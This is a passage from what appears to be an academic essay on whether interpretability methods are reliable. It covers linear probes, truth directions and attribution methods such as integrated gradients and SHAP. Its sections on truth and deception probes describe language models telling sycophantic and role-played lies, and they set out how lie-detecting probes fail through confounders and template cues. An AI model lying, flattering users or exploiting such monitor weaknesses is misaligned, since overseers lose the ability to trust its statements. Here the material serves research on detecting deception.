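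Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a bolder claim about the activation as a whole. They postulate that

h(x) = Az(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where the columns a₁ to a_M of the matrix A are the directions of M features and z(x) lists how active each one is. M is larger than the number of dimensions, but at most K features are active at once. There must also be a constant γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, which ensures that two different sparse combinations never produce the same activation. Peng and colleagues prove that, if inputs combine the features in enough different ways, no other equally economical set of directions reproduces all the activations exactly. Sparsity therefore removes the ambiguity that otherwise lets many sets of directions fit the same data. They tested the theory with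 sparse autoencoders, and about 70% of the directions that an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 of them found had matches in all the larger ones.

Even if this theory is true, a linear probe can fail. Its score for feature i is

w·h = zᵢ(w·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(w·aⱼ) over all other features j

and since there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles. Other active features therefore disturb the score.

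### Why accuracy alone proves little

Suppose a researcher has 500 labelled examples from a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. Write the activations as the rows of a matrix H, with 500 rows and 4,096 columns, and the labels as a list y of 500 numbers, each 1 or −1. Unless one activation happens to be an exact combination of others, the equation

Hw = y

has a solution for every possible y. A linear probe can therefore fit all 2⁵⁰⁰ ways of labelling the examples, including labels assigned by tossing a coin. Perfect accuracy on the examples used for fitting is no evidence of anything. The coin-toss probe would be right about half the time on new examples, which is why researchers report accuracy on examples they have held back. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for instance, fitted probes to between 700 and 1,400 examples in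 4,096 dimensions and tested them on 300 to 600 others.

Testing a probe on held-out examples does not expose every kind of memorising. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019 researchers used probes to find many kinds of linguistic information in activations, such as parts of speech. The test sentences reused words from the training sentences, so a probe could learn each word's label by memorising it. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could do well on new sentences only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

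In an invented example, a linear probe that is right on 95% of words for part of speech and 65% for the random labels has a selectivity of 30 points. A small neural network used as a probe might score 96% and 90%, for a selectivity of only 6 points. Its higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the model, because the probe could have learned any labelling nearly as well. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For parts of speech, probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but much less selective.

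A selective probe may still find information that the model ignores. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for this by deleting the information. The researcher fits a probe with weights w and removes from every activation the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w

She then fits a new probe to what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Finally, she runs the rest of the model on the altered activations and measures how much worse its predictions become, compared with removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues found that in BERT, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on the property.

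Neither check measures how much of a probe's score comes from something the network worked out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the whole input. The scores here are R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe accounts for, and the normalised score is

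U = (R² of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of one effect. To weight the studies correctly, the network has to infer how much their true effects differ, which it never receives as an input. On data like the training data, a probe for the total weight scored 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82, so U was 0.78. On data of a different kind, the probe scored only 0.40, but the floor was 0.09 and the ceiling 0.47, so U was 0.82. The score fell because the data contained less information, not because the representation failed, and the network extracted about the same share of the information as before. Garg also re-examined four well-known studies of language models, on geography, Othello, truth and the demographics of users. Some of their claims held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the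 text largely explained others.

### Linear decoding from networks that have learned nothing

The counting argument is no longer convincing once a probe does well on many new examples. However, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use a known result about random features to show that a probe can do this well even on a network with random parameters. Suppose such a network turns each input into d numbers. If the property of interest varies smoothly enough with the input, then as d grows there will almost certainly be a linear readout whose average error over all inputs is as small as we like. In the limit of large d, linear decodability therefore shows only that a network has enough features.

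They contrast this with a stricter idea, the linear world model. A network has one for a set of properties if its activations are mostly a linear function of those properties. To test for one, they run the probe backwards, from properties to activations, and measure how much of the variation in the activations the properties can predict. In a simulation with two hidden coordinates, a probe could read the coordinates almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide, but wide random networks had a backward score of only about 0.2. At a width of 1,024, networks trained to report the coordinates had a backward score of 0.99 if training penalised large weights and 0.78 if it did not. Ordinary probes scored 1.000 on both kinds of trained network.

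They then generated 10,000 pictures in each of two visual styles, all showing four people and two animals, and gave them to DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer with 768-dimensional activations. Probes for the 12 position coordinates reached an average R² of 0.88. The same architecture with random parameters reached 0.33, or 0.66 after they tuned the probe's settings, so training still made a clear difference at this size. The backward scores were 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the random one. In one of the styles, no 12 directions could account for more than 61% of the variation, and the trained network reached 35% of the possible maximum, compared with 5% for the random one. The trained network had therefore learned something about position, but position was far from the main source of variation in its activations.

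This result counts against a linear world model of position, but not against the theory of Peng and colleagues. If a network stores thousands of sparse features, twelve coordinates should account for only a small part of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives too little weight to sparse features, and they have not yet applied it to language models. For the truth of statements, at least, random features do not seem to be enough for a probe to succeed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on the language model Llama 3.1 8B with statements about animals. The probes separated true from false perfectly on the trained model, but hardly better than chance after its parameters were randomised.

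### Features that are not single directions

The strong version of the hypothesis has counterexamples. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and do the same for the months. A circle suits a repeating sequence because a line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days at opposite ends. Lee and colleagues report that other researchers have found numbers arranged in a spiral, and a recurrent network that stores a token's position in the size of its activations rather than their direction.

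A linear probe can still succeed on such a feature. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and w points at Monday, then Monday scores 1 and its neighbours, Sunday and Tuesday, score cos(360°/7), or about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe for Monday is never wrong. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has a separate direction for Monday, and pushing an activation far in that direction would move it off the circle.

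A probe's failure can also mislead. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the piece on a square as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, which suggested that the network did not represent the board linearly. When the probes instead classified the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The network did represent the board linearly, but the researchers had first probed for the wrong concept.

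### Probes for truth

If a network encodes the truth of statements along a direction, a probe could reveal when a chatbot asserts something that it represents as false. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that classifiers fitted to activations could distinguish true statements from false ones. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated statements. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, so a probe for truth has to score them differently. A probe that had only learned that Paris and France belong together would give both a high score.

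Later results were more encouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that linear probes on sufficiently large models transferred across topics and sentence structures, and that altering activations along the truth direction changed whether the model treated a statement as true. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation by proposing two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

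h = μ + τt_G + τp·t_P

where μ is an average, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements learns the sum t_G + t_P. If the two directions are at right angles, its score for a negated statement is

τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

apart from a constant. When t_P is the longer of the two, the probe will call true negations false and false ones true.

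Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted to simple statements about cities were nearly perfect on new statements of that kind, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0. At layer 7 the polarity direction t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers t_G became dominant and the probes began to work on negations. The two directions therefore describe a stage in the network's processing, though someone studying only layer 12 could easily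 have mistaken them for a permanent feature.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of truth in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The five basic kinds were truths of definition, fact, logic, fiction and ethics. They also included sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Another dataset inverted expectations by using prompts that ask for dishonest statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

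| Probe fitted to | Tested on | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sums | Simple, negated and combined statements about cities | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Any of the five basic kinds of truth | The other four | High | Ying and colleagues |
| The basic kinds of truth | Sycophantic and inverted lies | About 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |
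| Inverted lies | The basic kinds of truth | About 0.28 | Ying and colleagues |

Despite the failure on five cities, the model had some linear information about such counts, because a probe fitted to them directly scored 0.82. The wording of the prompt also matters. When the model was asked whether a statement was correct, the best direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. In the inverted lies, true statements carry the label "lie", so a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0. A score near 0.5 therefore suggests that the probes were tracking neither literal truth nor honesty.

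*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes from different question-answering tasks mostly point in very different directions and transfer only when their directions align. Ying and colleagues reply that poor transfer does not prove there is no general direction, since the probes may have missed it. When they fitted one probe to all their datasets, it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. But a probe fitted to several domains could combine a separate direction for each. Ying and colleagues suggest this might be why steering along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along most specialised directions increased it.

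They also report a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly. If w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, the measure is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

and it accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary angle between the weights. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since probe B comes from the same domain as the test data and is nearly always right there, it is not surprising that probe A does well exactly when it agrees with B. To use the measure on a new kind of lie, a researcher would need labelled examples of that kind to fit B, and with those she could test A directly.

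### Probes for deception

Detecting lies adds a further problem, because truth is correlated with other features in most training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers, half of them false. They then tested whether eight published linear probes would flag the falsehoods. Many did not, especially when true and false answers both followed the same instruction to play the character, so that the instruction could not be used to tell them apart.

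To find out what the probes had learned instead, they built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, the prompt makes a false answer more probable than the true one. In the second, the character privately believes the falsehood. In the third, the prompt includes an instruction to answer in square brackets, but the true answer is in round brackets and the false one is in square brackets. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. They then fitted a new linear probe to elementary facts and answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three tests.

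Whether a probe has failed depends on what we want it to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the statement fits the character the model is playing. Someone who wanted to know what the character believes would prefer some of the probes that fail by this standard.

Other studies also suggest that the training data is at fault. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile after standard training, but that fitting them to a wider range of writing styles, while keeping them linear, raised their mean AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, are less hopeful about a single detector. Their best universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, whereas matching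 probes to types of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose the matches after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gain, but their experiments on synthetic data suggest that this gain is achievable when the type of deception is known in advance.

### Whether probes can settle what a model believes

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state must meet four conditions to count as a belief. States of its kind should mostly be true, cohere with one another, occur across many topics, and guide what the model does. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes and similar methods are "too fragile to reap the results we need" for questions like whether a state is a belief.

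Friedman and Duede argue mainly that a successful probe leaves too many explanations open. The labels "true" and "false" in a dataset may coincide almost entirely with "widely believed by experts" or "reasonable", and a probe fitted to them could be tracking any of these. Current probes also cannot distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. A lawyer may treat her client's innocence as settled throughout a trial without believing in it. Her acceptance guides what she does, covers many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so it meets much the same conditions as a belief. We tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across settings. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with how a model behaves across many kinds of conversation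 and then use internal methods to explain that behaviour.

The objection is strongest against anyone who infers belief from accuracy on a single dataset. It is weaker against tests like those of von Klinski and colleagues, which deliberately change the circumstances and check whether the probe's output changes with them. Behaviour can also be ambiguous, since a model playing a flat-earther and a model that has come to believe the earth is flat may give the same answers. Internal evidence could help to tell them apart. Friedman and Duede allow for such evidence but deny that it matters most.

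### How the three views explain the record

A defender of the theory view can cite the case of negation. Probes that assumed a single truth direction failed, and the formula with two directions predicts that their scores will reverse in layers where t_P dominates. The formula also shows how to repair them, because the t_P terms cancel out in a balanced set of affirmative and negated statements, leaving only t_G. The weekday example is hard to reconcile with this view, since the probe for Monday is accurate although the theory of a separate Monday direction is false. Kumar's result is also hard to reconcile with it. If the linear hypothesis was true of those models all along, that was not enough to make the probes reliable, and the remedy was better data rather than a better theory.

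On the context view, probes fail when the layer, the prompt or the kind of lie changes because their success depended on those things. Natarajan and colleagues support this with the finding that the choice of instructions used to build a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Further training of the same model can matter too. Ying and colleagues' probes for basic kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 3.3 70B, against 0.62 in the chat version. The context view has trouble explaining why some probes work on material very different from what they were fitted to. A probe fitted to sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 sorted statements about cities almost perfectly, which would be odd if each probe worked only because of local facts.

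Researchers discovered all these failures by testing, which supporters of the testing view can cite in its favour, but several of the probes that failed had already passed tests, including transfer to new topics. *Rift* (2026) shows how this could happen. A probe fitted to a small model's lies about geography detected its lies about science and history perfectly, but there were only 12 facts in each subject, and the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template that produced the lies. The test was not severe, because a probe for templates would also have passed it, but a researcher would see this only if they already suspected the template. Von Klinski and colleagues likewise chose their three tests from hypotheses about what post-training ties to honesty, so the quality of the tests depended on ideas about how such models work. If their new probe, which passed all three, failed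 on a confounder that nobody had thought of, that would be awkward for the testing view.

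## Can a method with a sound theory still give unreliable answers?

The linear representation hypothesis could be false, so when a probe fails, a defender of the theory view can blame the hypothesis. Attribution methods are a harder case for that view. Mathematicians have proved that some of these methods produce scores that satisfy certain axioms on every network the methods apply to, so a defender cannot explain a failure by saying that the network broke the axioms. If a true theory were enough to make a method reliable, these methods should be among the most reliable in the field.

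### Two ways of sharing out a change

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slope of the output f along the way. The score of feature i is

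IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i, and the first bracket is how far that feature moves. Multiplying the two gives the part of the change in output that the method credits to feature i. The parts always add up:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IG_p = f(x) − f(x′)

This property, called completeness, gives the size and sign of the scores their meaning, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Integrated gradients also satisfy other axioms. A feature with no effect on the output gets a score of zero, and two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if their implementations differ. If a system's output is a weighted sum of several models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of the models' scores,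 a property that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls linearity.

Suppose a network computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ and the input is (2, 3). From the baseline (0, 0), the line to the input passes through the points (2α, 3α). The slope for x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 along the line, so x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, so x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. From the baseline (2, 0), x₁ does not change and gets 0, while x₂ changes by 3 with a constant slope of 2 and gets 6. Both sets of scores are complete, because each adds up to 6, the rise in output from baseline to input. But someone comparing the two features would conclude from the first baseline that they mattered equally and from the second that only x₂ mattered.

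Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The attribution method SHAP applies them to features. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values, or the average output if there are many baseline examples. With p features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

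where the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The formula is easier to understand as an average. Switch the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature i switches, and average this over all possible orders. In the product example with baseline (0, 0), switching x₁ first adds nothing and switching it second adds 6, so its score is 3.

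The two methods agree there, but not in general. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² × x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give ⅔ and ⅓, while Shapley values give ½ and ½. Both pairs add up to 1, and both methods satisfy all the axioms above. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs that the axioms single out integrated gradients each first restrict the kind of attribution method and the path it may follow. The axioms therefore determine neither the method nor the baseline.

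### A correct score and a wrong conclusion

A more serious problem can arise with only one feature. Let f(x) = x(1 − x), with input 1 and baseline 0. The output is 0 at both points, so the score is 0. The score is also 0 for −x(1 − x). But if x rises from 1 to 1.1, the first function's output falls to −0.11 and the second's rises to 0.11. A user who sees only the score cannot tell the two models apart, and may wrongly conclude that x has no influence on either.

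No other complete method would do better, because with a single feature, completeness requires the score to be f(x) − f(x′), which depends only on the output at two points.

Shapley values can mislead in the same way. In a 2021 study of the rules for admitting patients to cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues interpreted a Shapley value near zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. But a rule with a Shapley value of zero can still have an effect, as an invented example shows. A trial can apply rule A, rule B, both or neither, and the measured benefit is 1 if it applies exactly one rule and 0 otherwise. Adding A first raises the benefit by 1, and adding it second lowers the benefit by 1. These changes average to 0, so A's Shapley value is 0, and so is B's. Yet dropping either rule from a trial that uses both raises the benefit from 0 to 1. Liu and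 colleagues may have been right about their own rules, but they would need other evidence to show it.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turned examples of this kind into a general result. It concerns what a model would do if a feature changed by a limited amount. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher or lower value of some feature would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

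The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the axiom about votes. Here it requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

There are two further assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The class of possible models must also include models that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it. Moderately sized neural networks with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, meet this condition.

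Now suppose a user has to decide from the score alone between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. Call the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis the specificity and the probability of correctly rejecting it the sensitivity, each measured on the model where the user does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

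A user who ignores the score and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½ each, which is as good as the theorem allows.

With one feature, the score is f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. For any curve near x and any score φ, the rest of the curve can be drawn to pass through f(x) − φ at the baseline. A model whose output rises near x can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls there. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model may depend on one feature and ignore the others.

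The theorem is about the worst case. It implies that a score by itself guarantees nothing about nearby behaviour, but the networks people actually train might still be easier than the worst ones. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. The first is a calculation with very simple models, such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. They show that for suitable baselines the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For example, if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is

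(a − 1) − 0.64a = 0.36a − 1

while the slope at the input is 2a − 1. The signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time.

The second is a set of experiments on five tables of data, such as credit applications and the ages of shellfish, and three collections of small images. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each. To measure how each feature actually affected the output, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output at 20 points. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these effects little better than chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME were sometimes much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The networks were small by today's standards, which makes the error rates more dated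 than the theorem.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then give each feature its weight times its value, so a user can work out the effect of any change. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and does not use a baseline. For a small enough change, the gradient always distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that hardly does, whereas methods that are complete and linear can fail even for changes that small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore overstates the result when it says that no attribution method meets intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

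How far one can trust a gradient depends on how quickly the slope can change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if a model could be any polynomial, its gradient at one point places no useful limit on its values elsewhere, because some polynomial has that gradient and also passes through any other points one likes. The gradient becomes informative if there is a limit β on how fast the slope can change. If the slope at x is s and a feature increases by t, the output must rise by at least

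st − ½βt²

With s = 1 and β = 2, any increase smaller than 1 is certain to raise the output. The function x(1 − x) shows that this limit is exact. Its slope is 1 at x = 0 and falls at a rate of 2, so the output returns to its starting value at x = 1.

Users can also query the model directly instead of using scores. For example, they can test whether a watermark matters by changing its pixels many times and checking whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough for a ten-pixel watermark, if the output never changes faster than the input. For pixel changes of up to 5%, these runs detect a change in output of more than 1% over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is impractical for a whole image.

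The theorem is no objection to using integrated gradients for the task their axioms define, which is dividing the difference between a model's output and its output at a chosen baseline among the inputs. An accountant who has to allocate a change in a predicted price among several inputs may want exactly this.

### No best method for every neighbourhood

Many attribution methods look unrelated, since some use gradients and others delete features. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular ones all do the same thing. Each finds the linear function g that best approximates the model f on some neighbourhood of the input:

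g* = the g that minimises the average of loss(f, g) over the neighbourhood

The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in whether the loss compares outputs or slopes. The table gives five of the eight.

| Method | Where the linear function has to fit the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Points extremely close to the input |
| SmoothGrad | Copies of the input with random noise added |
| Integrated gradients | The line from a zero baseline to the input |
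| LIME | Copies with some features set to zero |
| SHAP | The same kind of copies, with Shapley weights |

A linear function that fits well in one neighbourhood may fit badly in another. For example, the tangent to f(x) = x² at x = 1 is 2x − 1. It is wrong by at most 0.01 between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, but by 1 at x = 2. Over the whole range from 0 to 2, the line with the smallest maximum absolute error is 2x − 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5. But this line is wrong by 0.5 at x = 1, where the tangent is exact.

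The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues generalises the example. Each linear function has a largest error over all inputs, and d is the smallest value this largest error can take, which is 0.5 here. However well a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another. This is because the explanation is itself a linear function, so its largest error is at least d, and any neighbourhood that includes the input where this error occurs has an error that large. If the model is linear, d is 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere.

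Even on a linear model, the methods return different numbers. For f(x₁, x₂) = 5x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), the gradient is (5, 1), while integrated gradients from a zero baseline give (5, 10). The gradient is better for deciding which feature to increase by one unit, and integrated gradients for working out how much of the current output comes from each feature. Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model's weights, which favours the gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous data, but someone who wants to divide the output among the features has no reason to accept this recommendation.

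They tested the theorem on networks that predicted a country's life expectancy or whether a borrower would pay on time. For each explanation, they changed the features with the lowest scores and measured how much the output changed. If those features were unimportant, the output should change little. Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP did best when the features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. Defenders of the testing view should be wary of this result, because which methods looked reliable depended on the choice of test.

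### Randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and his co-authors proposed a test that seems to avoid this choice. If an attribution method explains what a network has learned, its scores should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. To test this, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the input. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images and did no better than chance on new ones.

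When the parameters became random, the gradient changed as it should, but the output of guided backpropagation hardly changed. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while calculating the gradient, which makes its pictures clearer. Those pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods in the study fully passed.

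Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a picture of a bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had random parameters. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The outline survived partly because each score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets a score of zero, whatever the network has learned, so the shape of the input remains visible. The axioms still hold for all these networks, but a person who judges by the outline may think that a network still recognises birds after randomisation has destroyed that ability.

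These results led to two kinds of reply. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and even a good method would then produce similar maps for the two. They designed tasks where the right answer was known and a random network would not respond in the same way as a trained one. In one, they placed two photographs side by side and trained a network to name the object in one and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network, so it passed. The evidence is mainly example pictures, but it is enough to show that the method's maps sometimes depend on what a network has learned.

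*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to the design of the test. A common measure of similarity between two maps is close to zero whenever their pixels are uncorrelated. A method that returned random dots would therefore get an almost perfect result, because its maps would change completely each time. In Mayo's terms, this is not a severe test of whether a method is faithful to the network. The paper also shows that a faithful method's maps should not change completely. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, scrambling the layers above cannot make the grass affect the output, so a good method should give it a low score before and after.

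Binder and colleagues compared this test with another, in which they blurred parts of an image and checked whether the parts with high scores affected the output most. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output into shares and passes them back through the network, clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients. Yet layer-wise relevance propagation violates one of the axioms above, because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. If the blurring test is fair, a method can do well without satisfying all the axioms.

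The replies undermine the use of one randomisation test to rank methods or to dismiss them for every purpose. Neither reply rejects the principle that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. A method whose scores stayed the same whatever the network would be useless for finding out what a network has learned.

### Planted shortcuts in text

A more direct check is to make a network rely on something known and see which methods find it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* with language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or online comments as toxic or not. They inserted invented words into some of the training texts and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, one invented word meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In a second version, these words counted only if a third was also present,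 and in another, the order of two words determined the label.

They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcuts. On new texts whose labels depended only on the invented words, these networks were right at least 99.7% of the time, while networks trained on the original texts were right half the time. The invented words were therefore the most important ones in those texts, and a good attribution method should rank them at the top. If a shortcut has two words and only one of them is among the two highest-scoring words, the method's precision for that text is ½.

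Bastings and colleagues compared versions of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and LIME on BERT and an older kind of network called an LSTM. The best choice depended on the network and the shortcut. Some of the most popular versions did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well on BERT. The results also depended on details that users rarely report, such as which baseline they used and whether the calculation started from the final probability or from the number the network converts into it.

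In a review containing the word "eastwood", one version of the gradient gave that word the highest score, the gradient multiplied by the input and LIME both gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the network was relying on actors' names could have found support for or against that suspicion, depending on which method they chose.

BERT and the LSTM are small classifiers that predate current language models, so the ranking of methods is a poor guide to which one to use today. The procedure carries over more easily to newer models, because it requires only that researchers can train a copy of the network on altered data and confirm that the copy learned the shortcut. But the results only cover shortcuts made of particular words, and a method that finds those may miss a network's reliance on tone or on a chain of reasoning.

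### Whether the axioms were the theory in use

A defender of the theory view can accept all of this, because the axioms only define a feature's share of a change in output. Someone who uses the scores to advise a loan applicant also assumes that this share predicts the effect of changing the feature now. That assumption is part of the background theory for this use and is false, so the theory view predicts the failure. *The Dead Salmons* describes this kind of error as a mismatch between the quantity a method measures and the quantity a claim is about.

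Anyone can work out this mismatch before a method fails, so the reply is more than an excuse made afterwards. The formula for completeness includes the output at the input and at the baseline, but it doesn't fix the slope at either. But the reply also implies that proving the axioms is not enough to show that a method is reliable, because the proof covers only the undisputed part of the theory. The part that connects the score to the user's question needs separate support.

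The same gap appears when scientists use attribution to learn about the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfect explanation of a model that predicts perfectly does not establish how the phenomenon works. A network might forecast storms from barometer readings, and an attribution method might correctly give the barometer a high score, but barometers do not cause storms. The explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the weather only when combined with other evidence about the weather.

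Anyone who gives this reply also seems to grant part of the context view, because the question a user asks is one of the conditions of use. The same scores from the same network can be right for one question and useless for another. This fits well with Kane's account of validity, on which a test is valid only for a particular use of its scores. Oh similarly cites the impossibility theorem as evidence that methods built for a specific task are better than generic ones.

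Conceding that reliability depends on the question gives the context view less support than it seems to, because any theory applies to some questions and not to others. A defender of that view must also show that users have to learn from experience which conditions are favourable. This is false for the choice of question, because general mathematics is enough to show that complete scores are a poor guide to small changes and that gradients are a good one if the slope cannot change too quickly. Studying past uses would have been a slower way to find this out and would not have explained it.

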